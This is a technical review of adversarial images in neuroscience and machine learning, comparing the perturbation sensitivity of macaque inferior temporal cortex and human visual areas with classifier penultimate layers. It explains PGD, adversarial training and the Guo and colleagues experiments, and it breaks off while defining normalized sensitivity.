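# Adversarial Images in Monkey, Human and Machine Vision: Comparing Robustness at the Layer Before the Softmax

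## Adversarial images, the end of a classifier, and the primate visual pathway

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a computer vision system gives a wrong answer about it. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is chosen by optimisation to change the system's response as much as possible. Most research on these perturbations concerns deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers of simple numerical units that learn from labelled examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in these networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and added changes too faint to notice. AlexNet then labelled a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Other networks also misclassified many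 of the perturbed images, even networks that had learned from different pictures. The weakness remains after a decade of work on defences, and theorists are still trying to explain it, most recently in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

People usually see no difference between the two versions of such a photograph, so researchers have long treated human and monkey vision as proof that a visual system can resist these perturbations. Since 2018, a small number of experiments, some on people and some on macaque monkeys, have tested that belief. The monkey experiments record from inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. In a classifier, the closest match to IT seems to be the layer just before the softmax, the final step, which turns scores into probabilities.

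Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that, contrary to two common misreadings of "adversarial", the change to an image can be visible and the resulting answer can agree with human judgement. If the definition required an invisible change or a departure from human judgement, no image could be adversarial for a person, because altering a person's answer alters what that person perceives, and the comparison with machines would be impossible. They count an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label that people gave the clean image, and they assume that a small perturbation does not change the true category. That assumption becomes less safe as perturbations grow, so it matters how their size is measured.

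### How large a small change is

Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive each photograph at 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 150,528 numbers. Here each number runs from 0 to 1, so one step on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files is 1/255, or about 0.004.

A perturbation is a list of the same length, and a norm reduces it to a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the straight-line distance between the two images. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make under the chosen norm. From here on, a budget without a stated norm is an ℓ2 budget.

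Studies state their budgets in different units, so comparing the raw figures can mislead. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, so its ℓ2 length is √3 ≈ 1.73. Changing all 150,528 values in the image by the same amount c gives a length of c × √150,528, or about 388c. Elsayed and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ change of 32 on the 0–255 scale, which gives c = 32/255 ≈ 0.125 and a length of up to 48.7. Other studies state a mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per value on the 0–255 scale. The square root of the MSE, divided by 255 and multiplied by 388, gives the ℓ2 length. An MSE of 200 comes to about 21.5 and an MSE of 800 to about 43.

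| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 |
| A common budget for training robust networks | 3 |
| MSE of 200 | 21.5 |
| MSE of 800 | 43 |
| Every value moved by 32/255 | 48.7 |
| From one natural photograph to another (median) | about 130 |
| The whole image from black to white | 388 |

A budget of 3, spread evenly, moves each value by only about two steps out of 255. The same budget could produce a few conspicuous white dots, so the ℓ2 norm is a rough guide to visibility. At the upper end, staying within the budget no longer guarantees that the object stays the same. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a demonstration by Tramèr and colleagues that a budget above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting a different object into the picture, without using a model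 of the brain. An effect at ε = 40 is therefore much weaker evidence of a hidden flaw than an effect at ε = 3.

### Searching for the perturbation

Random perturbations are almost never effective. The standard way to find effective ones is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as the usual test of a network's robustness. It is a white-box attack, meaning it uses full knowledge of the system under attack. The attacker first picks a quantity to increase, usually the loss, which grows as the network's probability for the correct class shrinks. The search then runs as follows.

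1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells for each of the 150,528 values how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The calculation is the one that training already uses, run back to the pixels.
3. Move the image a short distance α in the direction of the gradient. In the ℓ∞ version, add or subtract α at every value according to the gradient's sign.
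4. If the total change now exceeds ε, shrink it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and after a set number of rounds keep the best result.

In symbols, with g for the gradient at the current image and Π for the projection, one round of the ℓ2 version is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right).$$

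For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier's score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one is 3x₁ − 4x₂. The clean image (0.60, 0.35) gives +0.40, a correct answer. The difference falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, +0.8). With ε = 0.10 and α = 0.06, the first step changes the image by (−0.036, +0.048) and lowers the difference to +0.10. The second step would bring the total change to a length of 0.12, so the projection scales it back to 0.10, making it (−0.06, +0.08). The image is now (0.54, 0.43), the difference is −0.10, and the classifier is wrong.

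With 150,528 values instead of two, the attacker's advantage is much larger. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this by the way small changes add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn, so the total grows with n even though no single input moves far. Under an ℓ2 budget, a perturbation aligned with the weights shifts the sum √n times as far as a typical random perturbation of equal length, or 388 times as far for a 224 × 224 colour image. Deep networks are not weighted sums from end to end, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the gap also appears in practice. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still classified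 half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that gradient-based searches will rarely do much better, but acknowledged that isolated stronger perturbations might exist. The sensitivity such a search finds in a network or a brain is therefore a lower bound on the true sensitivity.

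### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the learning process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. For each batch of training images, PGD looks for perturbations δ that raise the loss of the network as it currently is. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images, keeping the original labels. Random noise is a poor substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network for handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images after ordinary training, 17.9% after an early form of adversarial training, and 86% to 90% after training with random noise of the same size.

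This report calls a network trained in this way robust, and one trained only on ordinary images standard. Robustness is a matter of degree, and it comes with lower accuracy on clean images. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested a wide network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under their hardest attack, which could change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

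### The last steps of a classifier

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that recurs in the comparisons with the brain and is a good example of how a classifier ends. By the end of its last block of layers, the network has turned the 224 × 224 image into 2,048 maps, each a 7 × 7 grid of numbers. Each map records how strongly a learned feature is present at 49 places in the image. The network then averages each map into one number. These 2,048 averages, written h, are the feature units of the penultimate layer.

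Next come the class scores, or logits, one for each of the 1,000 classes:

$$z = Wh + b.$$

W is a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, and b adds a constant to each class. Every logit is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 units, which makes each row of W a linear readout. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

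Dividing one probability by another cancels the softmax sum, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities: log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ. In a three-class classifier, for example, a perturbation could lower the logit for "cat" by 3 from either a modest or a high starting value.

| Logits (cat, dog, car) | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of car |
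|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| 12, 2, 1 | 0.99994 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| 9, 2, 1 | 0.9988 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |

In the first row, the logits of cat and dog differ by 2, which matches the logarithm of 0.844/0.114. A drop of 3 from there changes the classification from cat to dog. The same drop from 12 to 9 barely changes the probabilities because they are saturated, meaning they are so close to 0 or 1 that they can hardly move. Both drops are the same size in the logits, but someone who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the second perturbation had done almost nothing inside the network.

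Adding 100 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The scale of a penultimate unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying the unit by ten and dividing its column of weights by ten changes no output. A raw change of 0.5, for example, means little until one knows how much the unit varies from image to image.

"Pre-softmax outputs" can mean either logits or penultimate-layer units, and the two can respond quite differently to the same perturbation. If a perturbation shifts the units by Δh, the difference between the logits of classes i and j shifts by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·Δh, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the corresponding rows of W. Small shifts that line up with the weights can therefore change the winning class, while large shifts in many units can leave it in place if they cancel in the sum.

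### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

The primate visual system also works in stages. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes a pathway from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and then through the cortical areas V1, V2 and V4 to IT, in the temporal lobe. Each cortical area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it. About 100 milliseconds after an image reaches the eye, activity that depends on the image has spread through much of IT. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles, and many V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an outline. IT neurons respond to more complex shapes and draw on larger regions of the scene. The region that drives a single IT neuron averages 10 to 25 degrees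 of the visual field, depending on the study. A fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees.

*Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025) describes IT neurons as narrowly tuned to complex combinations of features, whereas DiCarlo and colleagues, drawing on experiments with large sets of images, hold that most are broadly tuned. One of their example neurons responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 objects, and those objects had no obvious feature in common. This suggests that a single IT neuron is a poor detector of any one category, and that identifying a category takes many neurons together. Thresholding a weighted sum of the activity of a few hundred IT neurons is enough to identify objects across changes in position and size. Each row of W weights and sums the 2,048 units of ResNet-50 in much the same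 way, which is one reason Guo and colleagues loosely equate IT with the layer before the softmax.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and experimenters usually count the spikes in a short window after the image appears. The count varies between showings of the same image. A neuron that averages ten spikes for a picture might produce seven on one trial and thirteen on another. Researchers therefore repeat each image and average the counts. Averaging is unnecessary for a standard network, which gives the same output for the same image every time.

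To record the spikes, Guo and colleagues implanted two small grids of electrodes, known as Utah arrays, in the central and anterior parts of IT. Each had 99 working channels, with electrodes 1.5 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres apart. An IT site is one of these electrodes, and it usually picks up several neurons at once. The monkey kept its gaze on a fixed point while each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey. The team counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image came on. Because the arrays stay in place, experimenters can collect responses to many images over many days, though two arrays sample only a minute part of IT. Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, recorded responses to more than 25,000 natural images in macaques.

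### Monkeys in place of people

Implants of this kind require brain surgery, so nearly all such recordings come from monkeys. The macaque and human lineages split about 25 million years ago, and the case for using macaques as a stand-in for humans rests largely on behaviour. Rajalingham, Schmidt and DiCarlo (2015), in *Comparison of Object Recognition Behavior in Human and Monkey*, trained two macaques to tell apart 24 kinds of object, shown at random sizes, positions and angles against unrelated backgrounds. On each trial, the animal saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects. The 24 objects make 276 possible pairs, and 605 people did the same tasks online. Once trained, the monkeys matched average human accuracy and tended to confuse the same objects that people confuse. Their pattern of errors was statistically indistinguishable from an individual person's. Neither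 raw pixels nor a model of V1 reproduced this pattern. Kell, Bokor and colleagues (2022), in *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, later found that marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys, also closely resemble humans in their image-by-image behaviour.

This is good evidence that macaques and people recognise ordinary objects at a glance in similar ways. It does not settle whether they share weaknesses, because none of these pictures contained an adversarial perturbation. The anatomical match is also uncertain. DiCarlo and colleagues name the lateral occipital cortex and its surroundings as the likely human counterpart of IT, but do not consider the correspondence well established.

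### The assumed standard of robustness

Guo and colleagues open with the widely held view that primate visual systems are "the gold standard of robust perception". Elsayed and colleagues spelled out the practical consequences. If the brain resists a class of perturbations, it has some mechanism for doing so that engineers can hope to copy. If the brain is vulnerable too, security researchers might do better to build systems that stay safe even when their vision component fails.

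For years, the main evidence that human vision is robust to adversarial images was that perturbations computed for networks do not fool people. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because PGD uses a particular network's gradient to find a perturbation that fools that network, and a different visual system may be vulnerable to different perturbations. Photographs that fool AlexNet but not a person show that the two differ, but they do not show how the person would respond to perturbations computed for human vision.

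Nobody can compute the gradient of a monkey's brain, and estimating it by changing one colour value at a time would take 150,528 presentations for a single starting photograph. At 200 milliseconds each, that is more than eight hours, even without repeats to average out the noise, and Guo and colleagues' recording sessions lasted about five. Random perturbations would not solve this problem, for the same reason that they are weak against networks. Earlier research on IT mostly addressed other questions, such as whether neurons keep their preferences when an object moves, grows or appears in a new setting. Those changes are huge in pixel terms, so they reveal little about how neurons respond to images at a distance of only 1 or 3 from a photograph.

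A fair test of whether IT is really harder to disturb than a network's penultimate layer needs perturbations aimed at the neurons themselves and perturbation budgets in the same norm for brain and network. It also needs a common scale for responses, because neurons are measured in spikes per second and network activations have arbitrary units.

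## Whether the layer before the softmax corresponds to inferior temporal cortex

Comparing inferior temporal (IT) cortex with a classifier's penultimate layer makes sense only if the two do a similar job. Guo and colleagues claim only that they are loosely equivalent. They argue that single IT neurons respond to high-level features, and that IT neurons together underlie what a primate perceives and reports about an object's category and identity. A penultimate layer fits that description too. Weighted sums of IT activity can identify objects, as a classifier's weighted sums do, but for the analogy to hold, they must also succeed and fail where primates do.

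### Reading objects from IT with weighted sums

*Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates* (Majaj, Hong and colleagues, 2015) provides the main evidence for this. The team rendered 64 objects, eight from each of eight categories such as cars, faces and planes, and pasted them onto unrelated backgrounds. They varied position, size and rotation at three levels of difficulty, producing 5,760 images. The 104 participants saw each image for 100 milliseconds and chose among eight answers, which were the eight categories, eight cars or eight faces. For every target the team computed d′, which measures how well people tell the target from the alternatives, corrected for bias towards one answer. On a task where guessing gives 50% correct, a d′ of 0.5 corresponds to about 60% and a d′ of 5 to 99.4%. The 24 targets at three levels gave 72 scores. The team dropped the eight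 scores for individual faces at the hardest level, where people did no better than guessing, and kept the other 64.

Two macaques looked at the same images while electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Each image appeared at least 28 times, usually about 50, and the team averaged the spike counts from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. They trained linear readouts on the responses to some of the images and tested them on the rest. For an eight-way choice, they used eight readouts and took the one with the largest output as the predicted answer, just as a classifier picks the class with the largest logit.

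Majaj and colleagues tested whether the readouts did well and badly on the same tests as people. An individual person's 64 scores correlated with the pooled human scores at a median of 0.93. With about 100 or more IT sites, the team could not statistically distinguish the readouts' pattern of scores from a person's. Readouts from V4 did not match the human pattern, even with more sites. They did better than people on some tests where the view of the object changed little, and worse on tests where it changed a lot. Since V4 neurons respond to smaller regions of the scene, the team also checked a further 32 tests with every object at the centre of gaze. The correlation with human scores was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4, compared with 0.89 between people.

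Matching the level of human accuracy takes more neurons than matching its pattern. Majaj and colleagues extrapolated that 529 IT sites would be enough if each response were averaged over many repeats. A person sees the image only once, which raises the number about 60-fold, and each site picks up several neurons, which doubles it. The result is roughly 60,000 neurons, a small fraction of the roughly 10 million that send signals out of IT.

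The readouts worked even for planes, cars and boats, which monkeys seldom encounter. Majaj and colleagues infer that IT holds a general description of shape from which an animal can learn whatever categories it needs. Engineers use a network's penultimate layer in much the same way in transfer learning, where they keep the features it learned on one task and train a new readout for another. Guo and colleagues give this use as their reason for measuring penultimate units. In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) later predicted learning in people by combining the link from IT to behaviour with a model of how single IT neurons change with experience.

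This is strong support for the analogy on ordinary objects, but it leaves gaps for adversarial images. Each of the 64 scores averages over many pictures, so a readout could match the human scores while disagreeing with people about particular pictures, and an adversarial perturbation works on one picture at a time. The experiment also shows that a weighted sum is enough to predict behaviour, but not that the brain computes one. Finally, IT has other functions, whereas the penultimate layer of a trained ResNet-50 feeds only the 1,000 logits. Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto list the perirhinal cortex, the medial temporal lobe, the frontal cortex and several subcortical regions among the places IT projects to, and note that IT is critical for some kinds of visual memory.

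### Units, class scores and the best-matching layer

"Corresponds to inferior temporal cortex (IT)" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a network's units resemble IT neurons, that its class scores resemble a decision made from IT, or that one of its layers predicts IT recordings better than the others do.

Guo and colleagues measure the sensitivity of IT sites and network units one at a time and then average, so their comparison relies on units resembling neurons. They do not pair any unit with a particular site, but the comparison is easier to interpret if the units as a group carry the kind of information that IT neurons carry. There is evidence that many units do not. Researchers usually test a network by predicting neurons from its units. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, also predicted units from IT neurons. Networks that explained about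 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict at all. Predictions from one monkey's neurons to another's worked about equally well in both directions, which suggests that the small number of recorded neurons does not explain the mismatch. *Reverse Predictivity* treats this result as confirmation that the mismatch is real.

The size of the mismatch depends on training. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 without category labels and found that recordings from 168 IT sites explained 12% of the variance in its units. When they changed the training so that the network's responses varied along fewer dimensions, the figure rose to 29%, but the network predicted IT less well. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* similarly reports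 that network units that prefer one category, such as faces, are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the human brain regions with that preference. An average over all 2,048 penultimate units of ResNet-50 therefore probably includes many with no counterpart in IT. It is not known whether those units are more or less sensitive to perturbations than the rest, so including them could raise or lower the average.

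The nearest primate counterpart of a logit comes one step after IT, and is the evidence the animal has for one answer over another before it responds. IT recordings do not contain this evidence directly, so experimenters have to estimate it with a readout, as Majaj and colleagues did. Decision variable correlation, which compares the graded evidence of two observers image by image, also works at this level.

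Researchers can measure which layer best predicts IT. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a common procedure from Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by their similarity to the primate brain. For each of 168 IT sites, a program learns to predict the responses from network activity on 90% of the images, then predicts the responses to the remaining 10%. It does this ten times with different splits. The score is the median correlation, across sites, between predicted and actual responses. Researchers can repeat the procedure for each layer and choose the one with the highest score.

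*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reviews a 2014 experiment in which the last layer of a network best predicted inferior temporal cortex (IT) and the layer before it best predicted V4. But other layers may predict an area almost as well as the best one. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) points out that Brain-Score reports only the best layer for each brain area, not how well the others do. According to *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026), many entries on the Brain-Score leaderboard use a single layer for several areas, which is hard to reconcile with a strict pairing of layers and areas.

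### The layer that Guo and colleagues found closest to IT

To design perturbations for neurons, Guo and colleagues needed a network that imitated IT as closely as possible. They screened the layers of several ResNet-50 networks, trained with different adversarial budgets, by three criteria:

- **Similar arrangement of images.** A measure called CKA compares how two systems arrange the same set of images, so that images which evoke similar responses in one should do so in the other.
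- **Linear prediction.** Weighted sums of a layer's activity predict the responses of IT sites to images left out of the fitting.
- **Transfer of perturbations.** The team computed perturbations that strongly changed a layer's activity, showed the perturbed images to the monkey and measured how much the IT responses changed, without first fitting the network to any neurons.

The first two criteria were based on recordings of responses to 12,000 ImageNet photographs. All three criteria selected layer 4.0 of a network trained with a budget of 2. The transfer test seemed to separate the candidates most clearly.

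Layer 4.0 is the first of three blocks in the last stage of ResNet-50. The other two blocks, with six convolutional layers in total, separate it from the average pooling that produces the penultimate units. Kostousov and colleagues took their measurements in the same block, citing Muzellec and Kar's finding that it predicts IT best. The layer most like IT is therefore near the end of the network but before the penultimate layer.

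Guo and colleagues therefore based their model of IT on layer 4.0, but used penultimate units when they compared the network's sensitivity with that of IT. The model treats each IT site as a weighted sum of the layer's features, with separate weights for channels and image positions. Penultimate units are a reasonable choice for studying the features that feed the final decision, but they are harder to defend for comparing IT with the most IT-like stage of a network. Six layers of processing and an average over 49 positions separate the two stages, and these could change how strongly units react to a perturbation. In a standard network, the effect of a perturbation often grows towards the output. If it grows over these last blocks, units in layer 4.0 would look less fragile beside IT than penultimate units do. For robust networks, the direction of the change is hard to guess. Measuring both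 layers in the same networks would show directly how the choice of layer affects the comparison.

The screening also showed that the layer most similar to IT generally moved deeper into the network as the budget used in adversarial training increased. A standard ResNet-50 therefore probably reaches its most IT-like stage earlier than a robust one, and has more processing left before the penultimate layer. When Guo and colleagues measure both kinds of network at the penultimate layer, part of the difference in sensitivity could come from this extra processing. It is unlikely to explain the tenfold gap they report, but it is a reason not to assume that the penultimate layer corresponds to IT in every network.

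The transfer test is also preferable to a score on ordinary photographs, because a layer can predict responses to photographs well and still be a poor guide to responses to slightly altered versions of them, such as adversarial images. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examined models that predict activity in three human brain regions associated with faces, places and bodies. When a model was built on a standard network, an imperceptible change to a picture could turn a strong predicted response into a weak one. The same change altered the predictions of more robust models only slightly.

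Other studies used different outputs because they had different aims. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested models of IT by how well the models could control neurons. Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried to change both the neural responses and the choices of primates with images designed on a standard ResNet-101. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, and Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples*, compared whole networks with the human visual system.

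| Study | What it measures in primates | What it reads from the network | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, sensitivity | Spike counts at single IT sites | Penultimate units | High-level features, used in transfer learning |
| Guo and colleagues, model of IT | Spike counts at single IT sites | Weighted sums of layer 4.0 | Closest to IT on three criteria |
| Kostousov and colleagues | Spike counts at IT sites | Units within layer 4.0 | The block that best predicts IT |
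| Prince and colleagues | Responses of IT neurons | Features of a standard and a robust ResNet-50, fitted to IT | To test control of neurons |
| Elsayed and colleagues | People's choices after a brief look | Classifications by several standard networks | To see whether perturbations made for networks also fool people |
| Yuan and colleagues | Neural responses and choices | A standard ResNet-101, as the source of the images | To change neurons and behaviour together |
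| Zhang and colleagues | fMRI in five human visual areas | All eight layers of AlexNet | To find where image types start to look alike |
| Han and colleagues | fMRI and category judgements | All layers of VGG-19, in eight groups | To compare effects on the brain and on behaviour |

### Adversarial images in the human visual system

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It measures them in small cubes of tissue called voxels, which each hold so many neurons that nobody can match a voxel with a single network unit. Both groups therefore used representational similarity analysis. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how different the two response patterns are in a given brain area and records the result in a table. A second table does the same for a network layer. If the two tables correlate, pairs of images that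 produce similar responses in the brain area also tend to produce similar responses in the layer.

The method can connect networks with IT in both species. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with IT on the same images, using fMRI in humans and recordings from cells in monkeys. Models that categorised objects better also resembled IT more closely.

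Zhang and colleagues scanned three people, one of them an author, while they judged whether images showed an animal. The images were 40 photographs and two counterparts of each. One counterpart looked like meaningless noise, but AlexNet assigned it to the photograph's category with more than 99% confidence. The other was the photograph with added noise, which people still recognised but AlexNet misclassified. To make this second kind, the researchers repeatedly added random noise, keeping each addition that raised the probability of a chosen wrong class, until that probability passed 0.5. They also produced much fainter perturbations but did not use them in the scans, because people could hardly have told those images from the originals.

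The analysis covered V1 to V4 and the lateral occipital cortex (LO), which DiCarlo and colleagues name as part of the likely human counterpart of IT. The brain's responses followed what people saw, since in all five areas and all three people, the table for the originals was more similar to the table for the noisy photographs than to the table for the meaningless noise. Only 4 of 15 tests showed any reliable similarity between the tables for the meaningless noise and the originals.

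In AlexNet, by contrast, the noisy photographs became less similar to the originals in higher layers, and the meaningless noise became more similar. The noisy photographs were still closer to the originals in layers 1 to 6. There was no reliable difference in layer 7, the penultimate layer, and the meaningless noise was closer only in the output layer. One would expect this reversal to happen earlier, inside the network, since AlexNet gives the meaningless noise the same labels as the originals.

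Zhang and colleagues find this surprising because they assume that two images which look alike to a system must evoke similar patterns somewhere inside it. It is less surprising given how the last layer computes its scores. A logit depends on how far the pattern of 4,096 penultimate units extends along one row of weights, while the similarity analysis uses the whole pattern. An image of noise can score as high as a photograph of a dog along the "dog" row, even if the two patterns differ in almost every other respect. In this network, similarity between images therefore differs depending on whether it is measured from the penultimate units or from the class scores.

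The team also fitted models that predicted brain activity from AlexNet's layers, using only the ordinary photographs. Of 120 such models, one for each combination of layer, brain area and person, 113 also predicted responses to the noisy photographs better than chance, but only 9 did so for the meaningless noise. Forty photographs are a small training set, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the correspondence between network and brain holds under moderate noise and fails for images very unlike photographs.

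Han and colleagues tested more people and used perturbations closer to the standard kind. Fourteen participants saw 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Each picture appeared clean, with random Gaussian noise, and with perturbations from two white-box attacks on VGG-19, an older 19-layer network. The attacks were PGD and Carlini and Wagner, which optimises the perturbation with a different loss. All three kinds of noise made the network label every picture a gibbon. The PGD budget was large, allowing changes of up to 48 out of 255 at each value or an ℓ2 length of up to 73, although the search stopped as soon as the network gave the target answer.

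The perturbed pictures did not fool people. Participants had to press a button when two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate, and their average accuracy was 97.5% on clean pictures, 97.7% with PGD, 96.6% with the Carlini and Wagner attack and 99.2% with Gaussian noise. Response times did not differ reliably either. But the task was easy enough that a modest effect on perception could have gone unnoticed, because participants had 300 milliseconds to look and only a broad distinction to make.

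In VGG-19, the white-box attacks disrupted the last three layers most, including the penultimate layer and the logits. Gaussian noise had weaker effects, spread over all layers. The brain results are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues compared each human brain area with the network's average pattern for clean pictures. Under PGD, all six areas they examined, from V1 to the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the temporal lobe, had a significant positive correlation with that pattern. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, V1, V2 and the fusiform gyrus did. For clean pictures, no human area had a significant positive correlation with it.

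It would be odd if human responses to perturbed pictures really resembled a network's responses to clean ones while human responses to the clean pictures did not. More likely, the signal was too weak for a fine comparison, and Han and colleagues attribute the small correlations among the human data to low signal. When they reversed the comparison and averaged the human responses to clean pictures over all areas, the network's logits for clean pictures matched best, ahead of the penultimate layer. But that average includes V1, so it is weak evidence about the counterpart of IT. Their suggestion that a correction mechanism high in the visual pathway protects people from adversarial noise goes well beyond the data. People could have answered correctly because the perturbations targeted VGG-19 rather than people.

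That limit applies to both experiments, so neither measured how sensitive the human visual system is. fMRI is also far too slow to separate the first wave of activity through the visual areas from later feedback. Both scanners took one measurement every two seconds, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their signals probably mix the two kinds of activity. fMRI data are noisy as well. In *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings*, Leutenegger (2026) found that small networks had correlations of 0.15 to 0.30 with electrode recordings from macaque V1 and V2, but only 0.01 to 0.08 with human fMRI, although the two species had seen different images.

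### Later work on matching layers to areas

Leutenegger also compared the last stage of a standard ResNet-50 with macaque IT recordings collected by Majaj and colleagues. The correlation was 0.25, while the noise ceiling, the highest score possible given the noise in the data, was 0.79. That gap is large, although this was a small study by an independent researcher who later corrected some of its other results, and it assigned the last stage to IT in advance instead of testing every layer. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found a better match between nine networks and fMRI responses to 62 object images, after training the networks and fitting weighted combinations of their features to the brain data. The good match after fitting suggests that the networks contain much of the same information as IT, but in different proportions.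 It also means that a good fit is weak evidence that any one architecture is the right model of IT.

The expected order holds fairly well across the human cortex. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found the best-matching model layer for each small patch of cortex. Early visual areas matched shallow layers, and regions further forward matched deeper ones. The lateral occipitotemporal cortex, on the outer side of the brain, matched late layers best. Some ventral regions, on the underside, matched both early and late layers, so no single depth described them.

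In monkeys, the best-matching layer seems to change within the response to a single image. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) predicted IT activity from V4 activity in an early and a late time window, and compared the predictions with the layers of an 18-layer ResNet. The predictions most resembled early layers in the early window and late layers in the late window. Guo and colleagues count all spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds together, so their single number for an IT site may blend signals that appear in separate layers of a network.

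## How sensitive single IT sites and single network units are

Perturbations computed for a network are a poor test of a brain, so Guo and colleagues designed theirs to target neurons. For one IT site at a time, they searched for small changes to a photograph that would alter the site's firing as much as possible. They then compared the size of the effect with that in units of a network's penultimate layer, using the same limit on perturbation size.

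### A common scale for spikes and activations

Let rᵢ(x) be the average response of site or unit i to image x. Its adversarial sensitivity at that image is the largest change in response that any perturbation δ within the budget can cause:

$$s_i(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\,\big|\,r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\,\big|.$$

Because of the absolute value, a fall in firing counts as much as a rise. To put spikes per second (Hz) and network activations on one scale, Guo and colleagues divide this change by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the same site's or unit's responses over clean images:

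$$\tilde{s}_i(x,\varepsilon)=\frac{s_i(x,\varepsilon)}{\sigma_i}.$$

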